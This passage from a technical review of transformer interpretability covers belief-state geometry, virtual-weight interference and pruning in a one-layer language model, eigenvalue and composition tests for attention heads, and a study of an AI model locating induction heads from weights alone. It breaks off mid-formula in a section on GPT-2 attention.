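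A poor match between a probe's direction and the weights can come from the probe itself. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), several probes on a maze-solving network were 77.8% to 84.9% accurate, but their directions were unstable. A researcher should train several probes before concluding that the weights lack a direction.

### Belief states

The moves in an Othello game determine the board exactly, but in many sequences the past only makes some states more likely than others, so a good predictor has to track the probabilities of those states.

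A hidden Markov model generates sequences of this kind. It has a few hidden states, and at each step it emits a token and may move to another state, with fixed probabilities. An observer who knows these probabilities but sees only the tokens can calculate how likely each hidden state is. That list of probabilities is the observer's belief state. If η is the current belief state, written as a row, the belief after token x is

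η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where row i, column j of T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. The **1** is a column of ones, so dividing by ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1** makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

For example, take a process with two states. State 1 emits "a" 80% of the time and "b" 20% of the time, and state 2 does the opposite. After each token, the process switches state with a probability of 10%. The matrix for "a" is then

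T⁽ᵃ⁾ = [0.72 0.08; 0.02 0.18]

with a semicolon between the rows. Starting from η = (0.5, 0.5), the observer sees "a". The product ηT⁽ᵃ⁾ is (0.37, 0.13), which adds up to 0.5, so the new belief is (0.74, 0.26). A second "a" raises the probability of state 1 to about 0.84, while a "b" instead would lower it to about 0.43.

Each belief is a point on a line between certainty about state 1 and certainty about state 2 when there are two states, and a point in a triangle when there are three. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used a three-state process called Mess3, whose possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern of triangles that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream to predict the next token, ran it on every possible input, and used linear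 regression to predict the three belief probabilities from the final activations.

The predictions reproduced the fractal. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so it can't produce the pattern from arbitrary activations. The regression also worked on new inputs when they fitted it to only 20% of the data.

A second process emits two random bits, followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer can be in 36 different belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. No single layer contained all of these beliefs in linear form, but the regression recovered them from all the layers together. Distances between the recovered beliefs correlated strongly with distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) and much more weakly with differences in next-token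 predictions (R² = 0.31). The model was keeping information that would matter only later in the sequence.

The objection about unused information is stronger here than in Othello, because Shai and colleagues didn't edit the beliefs, and they say they hadn't tested whether the model has a circuit for updating them. It is weaker for Mess3, where different beliefs lead to different next-token predictions, so an accurate model must use that information in some form. But the model doesn't have to store it linearly. Someone had built a transformer by hand that solves the three-bit process perfectly without a linear representation of the beliefs, so knowing the process is not enough to predict how a model represents them.

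### How attention builds the beliefs

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, looked for the update in one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3. An exact update needs the previous belief, but one layer of attention can only add up separate contributions from earlier tokens. They therefore derived the best sum of this kind:

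belief ≈ π + Σₛ [P(current state | token s) − π]

where π is the belief before any tokens and each term is the correction that token s would justify by itself. In the two-state example, an "a" that has just appeared raises the probability of state 1 by 0.24. The correction shrinks by a factor of 0.8 with each step, because the process may have switched state since then. The sums can be compared with the exact beliefs:

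| Tokens seen | Exact probability of state 1 | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.74 | 0.5 + 0.24 = 0.74 |
| ab | 0.43 | 0.5 + 0.19 − 0.24 = 0.45 |
| aa | 0.84 | 0.5 + 0.19 + 0.24 = 0.93 |
| aaa | 0.86 | 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.19 + 0.24 = 1.09 |

The last sum isn't a possible probability, so something after attention has to correct it. In the models Piotrowski and colleagues studied, the activations after attention formed a fractal close to the one the sums predict, and the MLP then transformed it into the fractal of the exact beliefs.

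The theory also predicts the attention head's weights and outputs. If x is the probability of moving to each of the other two states in Mess3, a token's correction should be multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step. With x = 0.15, the attention weights were multiplied by about 0.55 with each step back, almost regardless of the tokens. The vectors that the OV circuit writes should point in one direction per token, towards the three corners of the triangle, and they did. When x is more than a third, 1 − 3x is negative, so the correction has to change sign at every step. One head can't do this because attention weights can't be negative. Models with one head learned a distorted geometry, while models with two heads learned the correct one by using OV vectors that point in opposite directions.

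The embeddings at the first two positions had the opposite sign from the one predicted, and the geometry after attention differed from the prediction when each token gave stronger evidence about the state. Piotrowski and colleagues didn't work out how the MLP's weights perform the final correction.

Here the weights helped explain a structure that other methods had found first. Piotrowski and colleagues knew the process in advance, and they found the plane that contains the triangle by applying PCA to activations from every possible sequence. An analyst with only the weights could have found part of this structure. The vocabulary has three tokens and the context has ten positions, so the OV circuit writes only 30 different vectors, and the analyst could compute these and the attention scores between positions. The results would show three token directions, with each token's influence fading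 at a constant rate. An analyst who also knew that the data came from a Mess3 process could work out x from that rate, since (1 − 0.55)/3 = 0.15. Without that knowledge, the attention head would appear to compute a weighted count of recent tokens, and nothing in it would show that the count represents beliefs about a hidden state.

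## A one-layer language model read weight by weight

A model of Mess3 has only three tokens, while a model of real text has thousands, many pairs of which never occur next to each other. Two studies by Anthropic researchers tested how well people can interpret the connections in a one-layer model of real text.

### SAE features with readable output weights

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues checked whether the SAE features of their one-layer model had sensible connections to the output. They multiplied each feature's direction by the MLP's output matrix and the unembedding, approximating the normalization step in between. This gave one virtual weight from each feature to each token's logit. The SAE had learned its features from activations alone, so these weights were an independent check.

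For the clearest features, the weights and the activations agreed. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Most of this feature's weights to the logits were near zero, but a small, separate group of much larger weights went to Arabic characters and the bytes that encode them. The neuron with the most similar activations responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and many of its largest weights went to Russian and Korean tokens. Features for Hebrew and DNA sequences also had readable weights, though Bricken and colleagues say they chose these examples because they were easy to check.

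In a broader test, a language model described each feature using text on which the feature was active, then judged from the description whether the feature should make a given token more likely. Half of the tokens came from the feature's largest weights and half were random. The language model was right 74% of the time for SAE features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. So activations and weights agree beyond the hand-picked examples, but the agreement is far from complete for a typical feature.

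Bricken and colleagues point out that a readable weight can still overstate what a feature does. The weight might be too small to matter, the normalization might change its effect, or the feature might be active only where other parts of the model make the token very unlikely. They ruled these out for the Arabic feature by removing it while the model ran on text, which worsened the predictions of Arabic tokens. Together, the 4,096 features in this SAE preserved 79% of the MLP's reduction in loss. When they shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and trained another SAE, they found many features for single tokens but couldn't make much sense of the others.

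Someone with the trained SAE could have labelled the Arabic feature without running any text, because its large weights are clearly separated from the rest. The feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, would have been harder to label. Tokens such as "fr" occur in both base64 and ordinary text, so there is no clear gap between its large and small weights.

The cluster around zero was the first sign of interference weights in a language model. Bricken and colleagues had trained a second transformer with a different random seed and found an Arabic feature whose activations correlated at 0.91 with those of the Arabic feature in the first transformer. The two features' weights to Arabic tokens agreed, but their weights to other tokens were mostly unrelated. Bricken and colleagues suspected that superposition had forced these other weights away from zero. The toy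 model by Olah and colleagues later reproduced the pattern, but it did not show whether any particular weight in a trained language model was interference.

### Rewriting the model as 331 million connections

To answer this, Turner, Wu and Batson rewrote a whole model as virtual weights in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Their model is the one from the first walk-through, with 2.9 million parameters and no normalization. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder that has 4,096 features. Every connection then runs between tokens, positions, features and logits, and belongs to one of six families:

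| Family | What one weight describes | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens → Logits | Direct effect of the current token or position on a logit | 5,120 × 4,096 ≈ 21 million |
| Tokens → Features | Direct effect of the current token or position on a feature's input | 5,120 × 4,096 ≈ 21 million |
| Features → Logits | Effect of an active feature on a logit | 4,096 × 4,096 ≈ 17 million |
| Tokens → OV → Logits | Effect on a logit when a head attends to a token or position | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 ≈ 84 million |
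| Tokens → OV → Features | Effect on a feature's input when a head attends to a token or position | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 ≈ 84 million |
| QK | Effect of a pair of tokens or positions on a head's attention score | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 ≈ 105 million |

The 5,120 inputs are the 4,096 tokens plus the 1,024 positions, and the factor of 4 is the number of heads. The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model. The rewritten model gives the same outputs as the original because Turner and colleagues add back the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder misses. They don't score this correction, so the results below leave out whatever it contributes.

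The three families that don't involve features contain about 63% of the weights, and anyone with the matrices and the tokenizer could compute those weights without running the model. The other three families depend on the transcoder, which needed text.

A virtual weight is a product of matrices in the original model, not a separate parameter. Those matrices also determine millions of other virtual weights, so Turner and colleagues could remove one by itself only in the rewritten version.

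### Effectiveness and helpfulness

The word "ACETYLCHOLINE" shows why size alone is a poor guide to what the model predicts. When the model predicts the final "E" after "IN", the direct path contributes most to " Mrs", attention to "ely", and the MLP to "ATION". The model gets "E" right because all three give it a fairly high score. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" goes to the logit for "utions", not " Mrs", because the direct path also includes the position.

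It is hard to know whether these connections are useful in some other context or just interference. Turner and colleagues therefore measure each weight's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, and its helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises when they remove it. A weight is harmful if its helpfulness is negative, and it counts as interference if it is either ineffective or harmful.

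The formula for effectiveness is

effectiveness(w) = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

where a lists the amounts that the weight adds to each logit, p is the model's output probabilities, and Var_p is the variance of the entries of a when each counts in proportion to its probability. E is an average over text. The result approximates the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the outputs with and without the weight. Its unit is the nat, which is also the unit of the loss. Raising every logit by the same amount gives zero variance, as it should, since the softmax ignores such a change.

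When a weight feeds a single logit j, the formula becomes

effectiveness(w) = ½ w² E[s² p_j(1 − p_j)]

where s is how active the source is. For a current token, s is 1 when the token is present and 0 otherwise. Only w² comes from the weight itself. The rest depends on how often the source is active and how plausible the target is at those moments.

Suppose a token accounts for one in every 1,000 tokens of text. When it appears, one logit has a probability of 0.00001 and another has a probability of 0.2. The token's weight to the first logit is 4, and its weight to the second is 2. The effectiveness of the first weight is ½ × 16 × 0.001 × 0.00001, or 0.00000008, and that of the second is ½ × 4 × 0.001 × 0.16, or 0.00032. The second weight is 4,000 times as effective as the first, although it is half as large.

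For weights that feed a single logit, helpfulness also has an exact formula:

helpfulness(w) = E[log(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw × 1(j comes next)]

The last factor is 1 when j is the actual next token and 0 otherwise. For a positive weight, the first term is negative, because raising the logit of j takes probability away from every other token. The second term is the benefit when j is the next token. With a weight of 2 and a probability of 0.2, the first term is −0.19 each time the source is active, so the weight helps if j comes next more than about 9.5% of the time and hurts if j comes next less often. The weight and the model's output are the same in both cases, so whether the weight helps depends only on the text.

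Both scores therefore require a lot of text. Turner and colleagues measured effectiveness on about 537 million tokens from the training corpus. For helpfulness, they used a billion tokens for each random sample of weights, because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, and these effects average close to zero.

Someone without real text could use text the model generated. This might give a reasonable estimate of effectiveness, which requires only typical inputs and the model's outputs. It can't reveal harmful weights, because when each token is drawn from the model's own probabilities, the average rise in loss after removing a weight is exactly the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without that weight, which is never negative. For example, "utions" would follow "IN" exactly as often as the model predicted, so the weight between them would seem helpful.

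### Weights that keep a feature off

Before effectiveness, researchers used two cheaper scores based on how often features are active together. For a virtual weight V from feature i to feature j, with activations aᵢ and aⱼ, they are

ERA = V × E[aᵢ × 1(aⱼ > 0)]

TWERA = V × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

Expected residual attribution (ERA) averages the source's contribution over the whole text, counting only tokens on which the target is active. TWERA, the target-weighted version, gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active. Both are zero if the two features are never active together, so they remove many connections the model never uses. *Circuit Insights* notes that TWERA values often differ greatly from the virtual weights.

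These scores can miss inhibition. If a strong negative weight keeps two features from ever being active together, both scores give it zero. To avoid this, Turner and colleagues calculate what the target feature would have done without the weight. Suppose a feature switches on when its input exceeds 1, and its input is 0.5, including −2 from one token. Without that token's weight, the input would be 2.5 and the feature would be on. Their method therefore attributes a change of 2.5 to the weight, even though the feature never switched on.

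Weights that affect attention need different treatment because raising one token's share of attention lowers the others'. If a weight adds 1 to a head's score for a token that receives 40% of the attention, removing it cuts that share to about 20%. This changes the output only if the token contributes something different from the tokens that gain attention, so even a large QK weight has no effect when they all contribute the same thing. Turner and colleagues' formula for these weights is more approximate than the one for logits. It assumes that small changes in attention don't switch features on or off, and that repeated uses of a token in the same text are independent.

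They don't present effectiveness as a big improvement over ERA and TWERA, and say that the scores are quite similar in practice.

### Why "IN" points to "utions"

In the training set, "utions" never follows "IN". The benefit term in the helpfulness formula is therefore always zero, so this large positive weight is harmful whenever it has any effect. Its effectiveness is only about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN", because other parts of the model almost always make "utions" very unlikely. This is the second possibility, which Bricken and colleagues considered and ruled out for their Arabic feature.

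When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second. That order is right, since "T" follows "IN" more often than "E" does. The other top tokens were also in capitals and could plausibly continue a word. Sorting by helpfulness gave largely the same top few tokens.

A reader who went by size would therefore have been wrong about what the model learned for this token. A careful reader might have distrusted "utions" because it is in lower case and forms no word with "IN", but this relies on knowing English and can still fail. "ATION" looks like a good ending after "IN", but "ACETYLCHOLINATION" is not a real technical term. A connection that looks odd might be correct for some kind of text the reader has never seen.

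The distribution of the weights doesn't help either, because the weights from "IN" are roughly normally distributed, with no separate group at the top like the Arabic feature's. The median weight is about a third of the largest, but the median effectiveness is 10,000 times lower than the highest. Effectiveness depends on the square of the weight, so the difference in weights accounts for only a factor of nine, and most of the difference in effectiveness comes from the text.

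This example is especially good evidence because it doesn't depend on the transcoder. Tokens and logits have known meanings, and a single matrix product connects them, so a badly chosen feature can't explain the result. However, Turner and colleagues trained the model for only one pass through about 98 million tokens, and its loss was still falling when they stopped, so longer training might have reduced some of the interference.

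### Two features with foreign-script tokens at the top

For some features, a weight's size is an excellent guide to its effectiveness. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text. Its largest weights go to the full stop used in East Asian writing and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights are very helpful. Its most negative weights go to tokens such as " European" and " fran". Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size barely changes the list, so a reader with the transcoder but no text would have identified both the feature and its effect.

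The same reader would have been badly wrong about another feature. It responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights go to Arabic-script tokens. Turner and colleagues found that these connections were ineffective and harmful, but a reader could hardly tell this from the list alone. The list is about as coherent as the one for the Chinese feature, and a similar list of Arabic tokens was correct for Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature.

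Interference probably picks out tokens from a single script because the model stores related tokens in similar directions. If the French feature's direction overlaps with one Arabic token, it will overlap with many others. Training puts little pressure on the model to correct this, since Arabic tokens are already very unlikely in a French sentence. A list of related tokens is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, as with the readable singular vectors discussed earlier.

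Sorting the French feature's list by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down, but some of the most harmful weights are still mixed in with helpful ones at fairly high effectiveness. An analyst who can run the model on text but doesn't check which tokens come next would still make some mistakes.

### A newline feature that depends on attention

The last example is a feature strongly active only on newlines. The 50 texts that activate it most all contain repeated declarations in programming languages such as Java, TypeScript and C#. The feature predicts more newlines and other whitespace.

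The feature's input weight from the newline token is small and hard to pick out among many others, although someone reading the weights would expect it to be large and positive. The largest positive weights come from positions in the text, which suggests that the feature tracks position. The strongest negative weights come from whitespace tokens, even though some of these weakly activate the feature.

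The position weights were misleading, because position also reaches the feature through attention and the two contributions nearly cancel. Turner and colleagues compared them in 271 texts and found that as one rose, the other fell by almost the same amount (a slope of −0.993, with an r² of 0.912). Their sum was roughly constant and never exceeded about 30% of the input needed to switch the feature on. Both sets of weights are in the matrices, but the contribution through attention also depends on where the heads attend, so the cancellation is hard to find without running the model.

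The real trigger comes through attention to earlier tokens that are common in code, such as "public" and ");". Newlines and other whitespace receive similar amounts of this input. The negative direct weights then stop most whitespace tokens from activating the feature. In made-up numbers, suppose the feature needs an input of 5 and that attention supplies 6 in a block of declarations but only 1 in ordinary prose. The direct weights add 0.2 for a newline and −4 for a space:

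| Current token | Text | From attention | Direct weight | Total | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newline | Code | 6 | 0.2 | 6.2 | On |
| Space | Code | 6 | −4 | 2 | Off |
| Newline | Prose | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | Off |

The newline's own weight makes almost no difference here. What matters is that it lacks the large negative weight of the space.

Turner and colleagues worked this out because effectiveness and helpfulness both rank the whitespace and newline weights near the top. Someone reading the weights without any text would have correctly seen that the feature predicts newlines and that it has strong negative weights from whitespace. But they would probably have misidentified what activates the feature, because no single weight contains the rule "a newline in a block of code". *Circuit Insights* draws the same boundary in larger models, using weights to describe features that respond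 to particular tokens and relying on text for features that depend on context.

### The most effective weights in the whole model

Turner and colleagues chose these four examples to make particular points, so they also sampled weights from all six families. In the first sample, they measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights that covered the full range of effectiveness, with extra weights from the extremes.

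The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss, as expected. In the middle range, effectiveness didn't distinguish helpful weights from harmful ones. The most effective weights were all helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

Turner and colleagues repeated the comparison using the size of the weights. The largest helpful weights exceeded the largest harmful ones in some families but not in others. The very top of the list is therefore reliable for someone who can measure effectiveness, but not for someone who has only the weights.

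This pattern makes sense for a model trained to reduce its loss. If a harmful weight had a large effect on the predictions, it would produce a strong training signal, and gradient descent would shrink it. A large weight that seldom affects the predictions produces almost no signal, so it can stay large.

### Removing weights

If most virtual weights are interference, it should be possible to delete them and keep a smaller model that people can read. Turner and colleagues removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text that they had not used for scoring:

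| Share of weights removed | Weights left | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

Guessing evenly among 4,096 tokens gives a loss of 8.32, and training reduces it to 3.38. Removing 85% of the weights loses about 1.4% of that improvement. Removing 99% leaves roughly as many weights as the original model has parameters, but makes the predictions much worse.

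Without text, the obvious way to prune is to remove the smallest weights first. This did far worse than ranking weights using text at every level of pruning. It also did worse within each family of weights, except for negative weights from features to logits. Both methods started from the same 331 million weights and differed only in how they ranked them, so this comparison is the study's clearest measure of what text adds.

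The pruned model is still not easy to read. Even with 85% of the weights removed, it has about 17 times as many weights as the original model has parameters. That size could be acceptable if each remaining weight had a clear meaning, but the French feature suggests that some are harmful and misleading.

### Counting the helpful weights

A better score might allow more pruning. To find out how much more, Turner and colleagues directly measured the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly sampled weights. Of these, 47.6% had a positive average effect, 12.7% had no effect at all, and the remaining weights, about 40%, were harmful on average.

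The 47.6% figure is less informative than it seems, because about half of the weights that do almost nothing will look helpful by chance. But tens of percent of the weights still had a helpful effect that was statistically distinguishable from zero. In a model with 331 million virtual weights, that means tens of millions of helpful connections.

Most of these weights barely matter individually. When Turner and colleagues added up the positive effects in their sample, 2.43% of the weights accounted for 90% of the total, and 13.6% accounted for 99%. Across the full model, these shares correspond to about 8 million and 45 million weights. The smaller number is only about three times the size of the original model, which seems much more manageable.

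There are reasons to be careful with this result. In the sample, 2.43% is fewer than 200 weights, so a handful of very helpful ones could shift the estimate. Finding the right 8 million would require measuring the helpfulness of all 331 million, which takes a lot of computation even in a model this small. The effects also don't add up when many weights are removed at once. If they did, losing a tenth of the model's 4.94-nat improvement would raise the loss by about 0.5 nats, roughly seven times the increase from removing 85% of the weights by effectiveness.

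The harmful weights were numerous but weak. In the sample, their combined effect was about a thirteenth that of the helpful weights. Interference therefore hinders someone reading the model much more than it harms the model's predictions.

### Why a better score may not be enough

Turner and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is the basis, the set of units they draw connections between. Removing weights by their effectiveness score can already leave roughly the share that is helpful, so a more accurate score would have little left to remove.

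A poor basis can turn a simple rule into thousands of helpful weights. Suppose 100 tokens end a word and another 100 begin one, and the model has learned that any token in the first group can precede any in the second. If weights connect the tokens directly, this rule takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 of them, and removing any one makes the model slightly worse. With one unit for "a word has just ended" and another for "a word begins", the same rule takes 201 weights: 100 into the first unit, one between the two units and 100 out of the second. No way of scoring the 10,000 weights would reveal this shorter description, because they all help.

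Turner and colleagues suggest grouping tokens by language or part of speech in this way. They also say that some of their transcoder's features still respond to several unrelated things, and that the attention heads probably do too. This supports their view that the basis could improve, but they haven't yet found one that makes the model sparse. Changing the basis alone won't remove interference. They expect similar interference between the components that Goodfire's method finds by splitting the weights, because those components would still communicate through the same narrow residual stream. Another approach is to avoid the problem during training by forcing most weights to zero, as in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025).

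The case against better scores is strongest for scores that rate one weight at a time. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns a ranking by testing sets of weights together, which allows for interactions between them. In Olah and colleagues' toy model with 128 features, it separated real weights from interference more cleanly than the other methods in the comparison. Keeping only its top-ranked weights gave a lower loss than the full model. The toy model is far smaller and has a known answer, so the result may not carry over to 331 million weights in a language model.

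## Attention heads found from weights and checked on text

A single virtual weight can mislead because its size may come from interference. A pattern across a whole matrix is safer evidence, and some attention heads behave regularly enough to produce one. The simplest such behavior is copying, in which a head attends to an earlier token and raises that token's logit. This helps prediction because a word that has appeared once in a text is likely to appear again.

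### Copying and eigenvalues

Whether a head copies depends on its full OV product, W_U W_O W_V W_E, which gives how much attending to each token changes every logit. Elhage and colleagues test for copying using the eigenvalues of this product. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a vector v that M only stretches or flips, so that Mv = λv, and λ is its eigenvalue. Here v is a weighted combination of tokens. A positive λ means that attending to this combination raises the logits of the same combination, and a negative λ means it lowers them.

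Three made-up heads with a vocabulary of two tokens show how the test works and how it can fail:

| What the head does | Effect of attending to "red" on the logits of "red" and "blue" | Effect of attending to "blue" on the same logits | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | +2, +1 | +1, +2 | 3 and 1 |
| Swaps | +1, +2 | +2, +1 | 3 and −1 |
| Always favours "blue" | −1, +3 | −2, +4 | 2 and 1 |

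In the first two heads, the eigenvalue 3 belongs to the combination (1, 1), which raises both logits equally and so doesn't change the softmax output. The other eigenvalue belongs to (1, −1), or "red" minus "blue". The copying head turns this into (2 − 1, 1 − 2) = (1, −1), so its eigenvalue is 1. The swapping head turns it into (−1, 1), so its eigenvalue is −1.

The third head has two positive eigenvalues but lowers the logit of "red" when it attends to "red". Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen, because eigenvectors don't have to be perpendicular. They treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying but not as proof. The eigenvalues of any matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, so positive eigenvalues guarantee that tokens raise their own logits on average.

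The calculation takes little compute even for a large vocabulary. For a head with 64-dimensional values, the full OV product has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues. The 64 × 64 matrix W_V W_E W_U W_O has the same nonzero eigenvalues, because moving a matrix from one end of a product to the other leaves them unchanged. In a random matrix, positive and negative eigenvalues are equally common. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in Elhage and colleagues' one-layer model were copying heads, which agreed with the largest entries in the tables. In somewhat larger models, they found heads that copy the gender, number or tense of nearby words, which makes it hard to settle on one definition of copying.

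### Composition between layers

An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again. A previous-token head in the earlier layer attends from "Dursley" to "Mrs" and adds a vector to the stream at "Dursley" recording that "Mrs" came before it. At the second "Mrs", the induction head's query matches this record, so the head attends to "Dursley". Its OV circuit then copies "Dursley" and raises its logit.

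The induction head's keys are partly built from the other head's output, which Elhage and colleagues call K-composition. They measure it with the score

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

where W_QK is the QK product of the later head, W_OV is the OV product of the earlier one, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries (the Frobenius norm). The score is zero if the later head's keys ignore every direction that the earlier head writes to. If the two matrices have random orientations, it is about 1/√d in a stream of d dimensions, or 0.05 when d is 384. Elhage and colleagues subtract a baseline of this kind. Transposing W_QK gives the score for queries (Q-composition), and replacing it with the later head's OV product gives the score for values (V-composition).

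A high K-composition score shows that one head reads from another, but not that it matches identical tokens and copies, as an induction head must. Elhage and colleagues therefore checked the eigenvalues of W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV W_E, which are positive if the head prefers positions whose previous token is the same as the current one. In their two-layer model, all the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both this product and the full OV product. They had first noticed these heads because of their high composition scores, but a high score doesn't make the eigenvalues positive, so the eigenvalues added evidence. The runs on repeated random tokens were a separate check.

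The composition scores first published for this model were wrong. The software had moved matrices from one end of the product to the other, which is valid for eigenvalues but not for the Frobenius norm. The corrected scores still showed the link to the previous-token head, but they also showed that two of the induction heads read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the model was more complicated than the first diagram suggested. A calculation on weights can give a plausible result while measuring the wrong quantity, which is a good reason to check the result on a running model.

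### Claude's search for induction heads

Kundu made the most direct comparison between heads found in weights and heads found in activations. The study used three character-level transformers, trained on Python code, romanised Japanese and English. Each has 7.1 million parameters, four layers of six heads and a residual stream of 384 dimensions. Claude Opus 5.5 had to name the induction heads and previous-token heads using up to 40 steps of computation on the weight arrays, without the token or position embeddings and without running a forward pass. It made five attempts per model, and Kundu wrote the grading rules before the first one.

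The correct answers came from running the full models on random characters repeated twice. A head counted as an induction head if, from the second copy, it gave an average of at least 0.3 of its attention to the character after the matching one in the first copy. Previous-token heads had to pass the same threshold for attention to the preceding character. In the results, "3.1" means head 1 of layer 3, with both numbers counted from zero:

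| Training text | Measured induction head and its score | Claude's most common answer | Measured previous-token heads | Claude's most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 3.1 (0.52) | 3.0, 3.1, 3.4, 3.5 (5 of 5 runs) | 0.3, 2.0 | 0.3 (3 of 5) |
| Romanised Japanese | 3.2 (0.36) | 3.2 (5 of 5) | 0.2 | 0.2 (5 of 5) |
| English | 3.3 (0.57) | 3.0, 3.2, 3.3 (3 of 5) | 0.0 | 0.0 (4 of 5) |

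Claude named the measured induction head in all 15 runs. In every run, each head it named had a higher measured induction score than every head it left out.

Claude named too many heads. The mean F1, which combines precision (the share of named heads that are correct) and recall (the share of correct heads that are named), was 0.70. For Python, only one of the four heads Claude named was correct, which gives a precision of 0.25, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.4. The extra heads in the Python and English models had measured scores between 0.03 and 0.19. Some may be weak induction heads, in which case part of the error comes from the cutoff Kundu chose.

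An answer that lists four of the six heads in a layer could easily include the right one by chance. The ranking is better evidence. Even if Claude had known to look only in the last layer, random guesses would pick the top four heads in one model, the top one in another and the top three in the third only once in 15 × 6 × 20 = 1,800 tries. But there were only three models, and the attempts on each gave similar answers, so the 15 runs amount to far fewer than 15 independent tests.

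Claude used a method close to that of Elhage and colleagues, although the prompt didn't suggest it. Claude computed the QK and OV products of each head, compared composition scores with those of random matrices, and tested whether later heads matched tokens through an earlier head's output. It also separated the part of the residual stream that carries tokens from the part that carries positions, without having either embedding. Kundu read all the code that an automatic check had flagged and found no forward passes. Still, the task named the two types of head to look for, and both are well known, so the experiment doesn't show that Claude could have recognised a head with an unfamiliar function.

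Previous-token heads were harder to find in the Python model. The mean F1 across the three models was 0.78, but no run found the Python model's strongest previous-token head, head 2.0, which scored 0.66. Claude had concluded that previous-token heads must be in layer 0. This is a natural mistake because positions enter the stream before layer 0, but they usually stay there, so a head in layer 2 can still read them.

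Even in layer 0, Claude partly had to guess which head attends to the previous token. A head can find that token by rotating the position vectors, and its QK product contains the rotation angles. Without the position embeddings, these angles show how the heads' offsets compare, but not which head looks back by exactly one. Three Python runs correctly chose head 0.3, and the other two chose 0.4 and 0.5.

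GPT-6 Astra did better in the study that Kundu replicated, by Takehi and colleagues. It listed exactly the measured copying heads in all three of their models, which were almost the same size. But their Python model had three heads above the threshold while Kundu's had one, so a long list was less likely to be wrong. The two studies also used different networks and numbers of attempts, so we can't tell which language model reads weights better. Kundu judged the replication partial overall because Claude failed to name the training language, which was the other half of the task.

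### Joining pieces of words in GPT-2

GPT-2 small is larger than the models compared here, but researchers have read several heads in its first layer in a similar way. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied how this layer begins to join words that the tokenizer has split, such as "sapiens", which becomes " sap" and "iens". They worked from the weights, without running the model, and split the score for attending from position i to position j into six terms:

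score = eᵢᵀWeⱼ + pᵢᵀWpⱼ + pᵢᵀWeⱼ + eᵢᵀWpⱼ + bᵀeⱼ + bᵀpⱼ

Here W is the head's QK product, e and p are the token and position embeddings after GPT-2's normalization rescales them, and b comes from the query bias.

The first term measures how strongly two tokens attract each other regardless of position. When the current token is "iens", head 7's two highest-scoring tokens out of 50,257 are " sap" and "Al", which combine with it to form "sapiens" and "Aliens". For " Jackson", the top tokens include " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael".

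To test this beyond a few examples, Kamoda and colleagues counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. They measured how well each head's scores picked out the tokens that often come just before the current one. On this measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 7 scored 0.88, head 11 scored 0.81, and head 1 scored 0.40. The table for head 1 has a strong diagonal, which means that the head attends to repeats of the same token.

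Joining pieces also requires attending to nearby tokens. The last term rises steadily with position, while the second term oscillates. After the softmax, their sum favours the most recent tokens regardless of the text. The weights also explain why some heads attend strongly to the first token in a text. Its position embedding has an unusually large variance, so normalization divides its score by a larger number, which moves a negative score closer to zero.

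When Kamoda and colleagues ran the model on OpenWebText, head 7 attended to nearby tokens much as the two position terms predicted, but head 1 did not. They attribute the difference to head 1's token-to-token term, which varies far more than its position terms. Although all six terms come from the weights, which one dominates depends partly on the tokens in the text.

The analysis covers where the heads attend, but not what they write or how the MLP uses it. It also doesn't explain how the model avoids joining a word that is already complete. Some newer models lack the learned position embeddings and biases that the six-term split depends on.

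### Calibrating the weights with one text

The softmax turns scores into attention by dividing by a total that depends on every token so far. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025), Gibson found that for some heads in GPT-2 small's first layer, this total changes so little that a single text is enough to estimate it.

With the current token fixed, the attention paid to position i is approximately

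pᵢ c(xᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ c(xⱼ)

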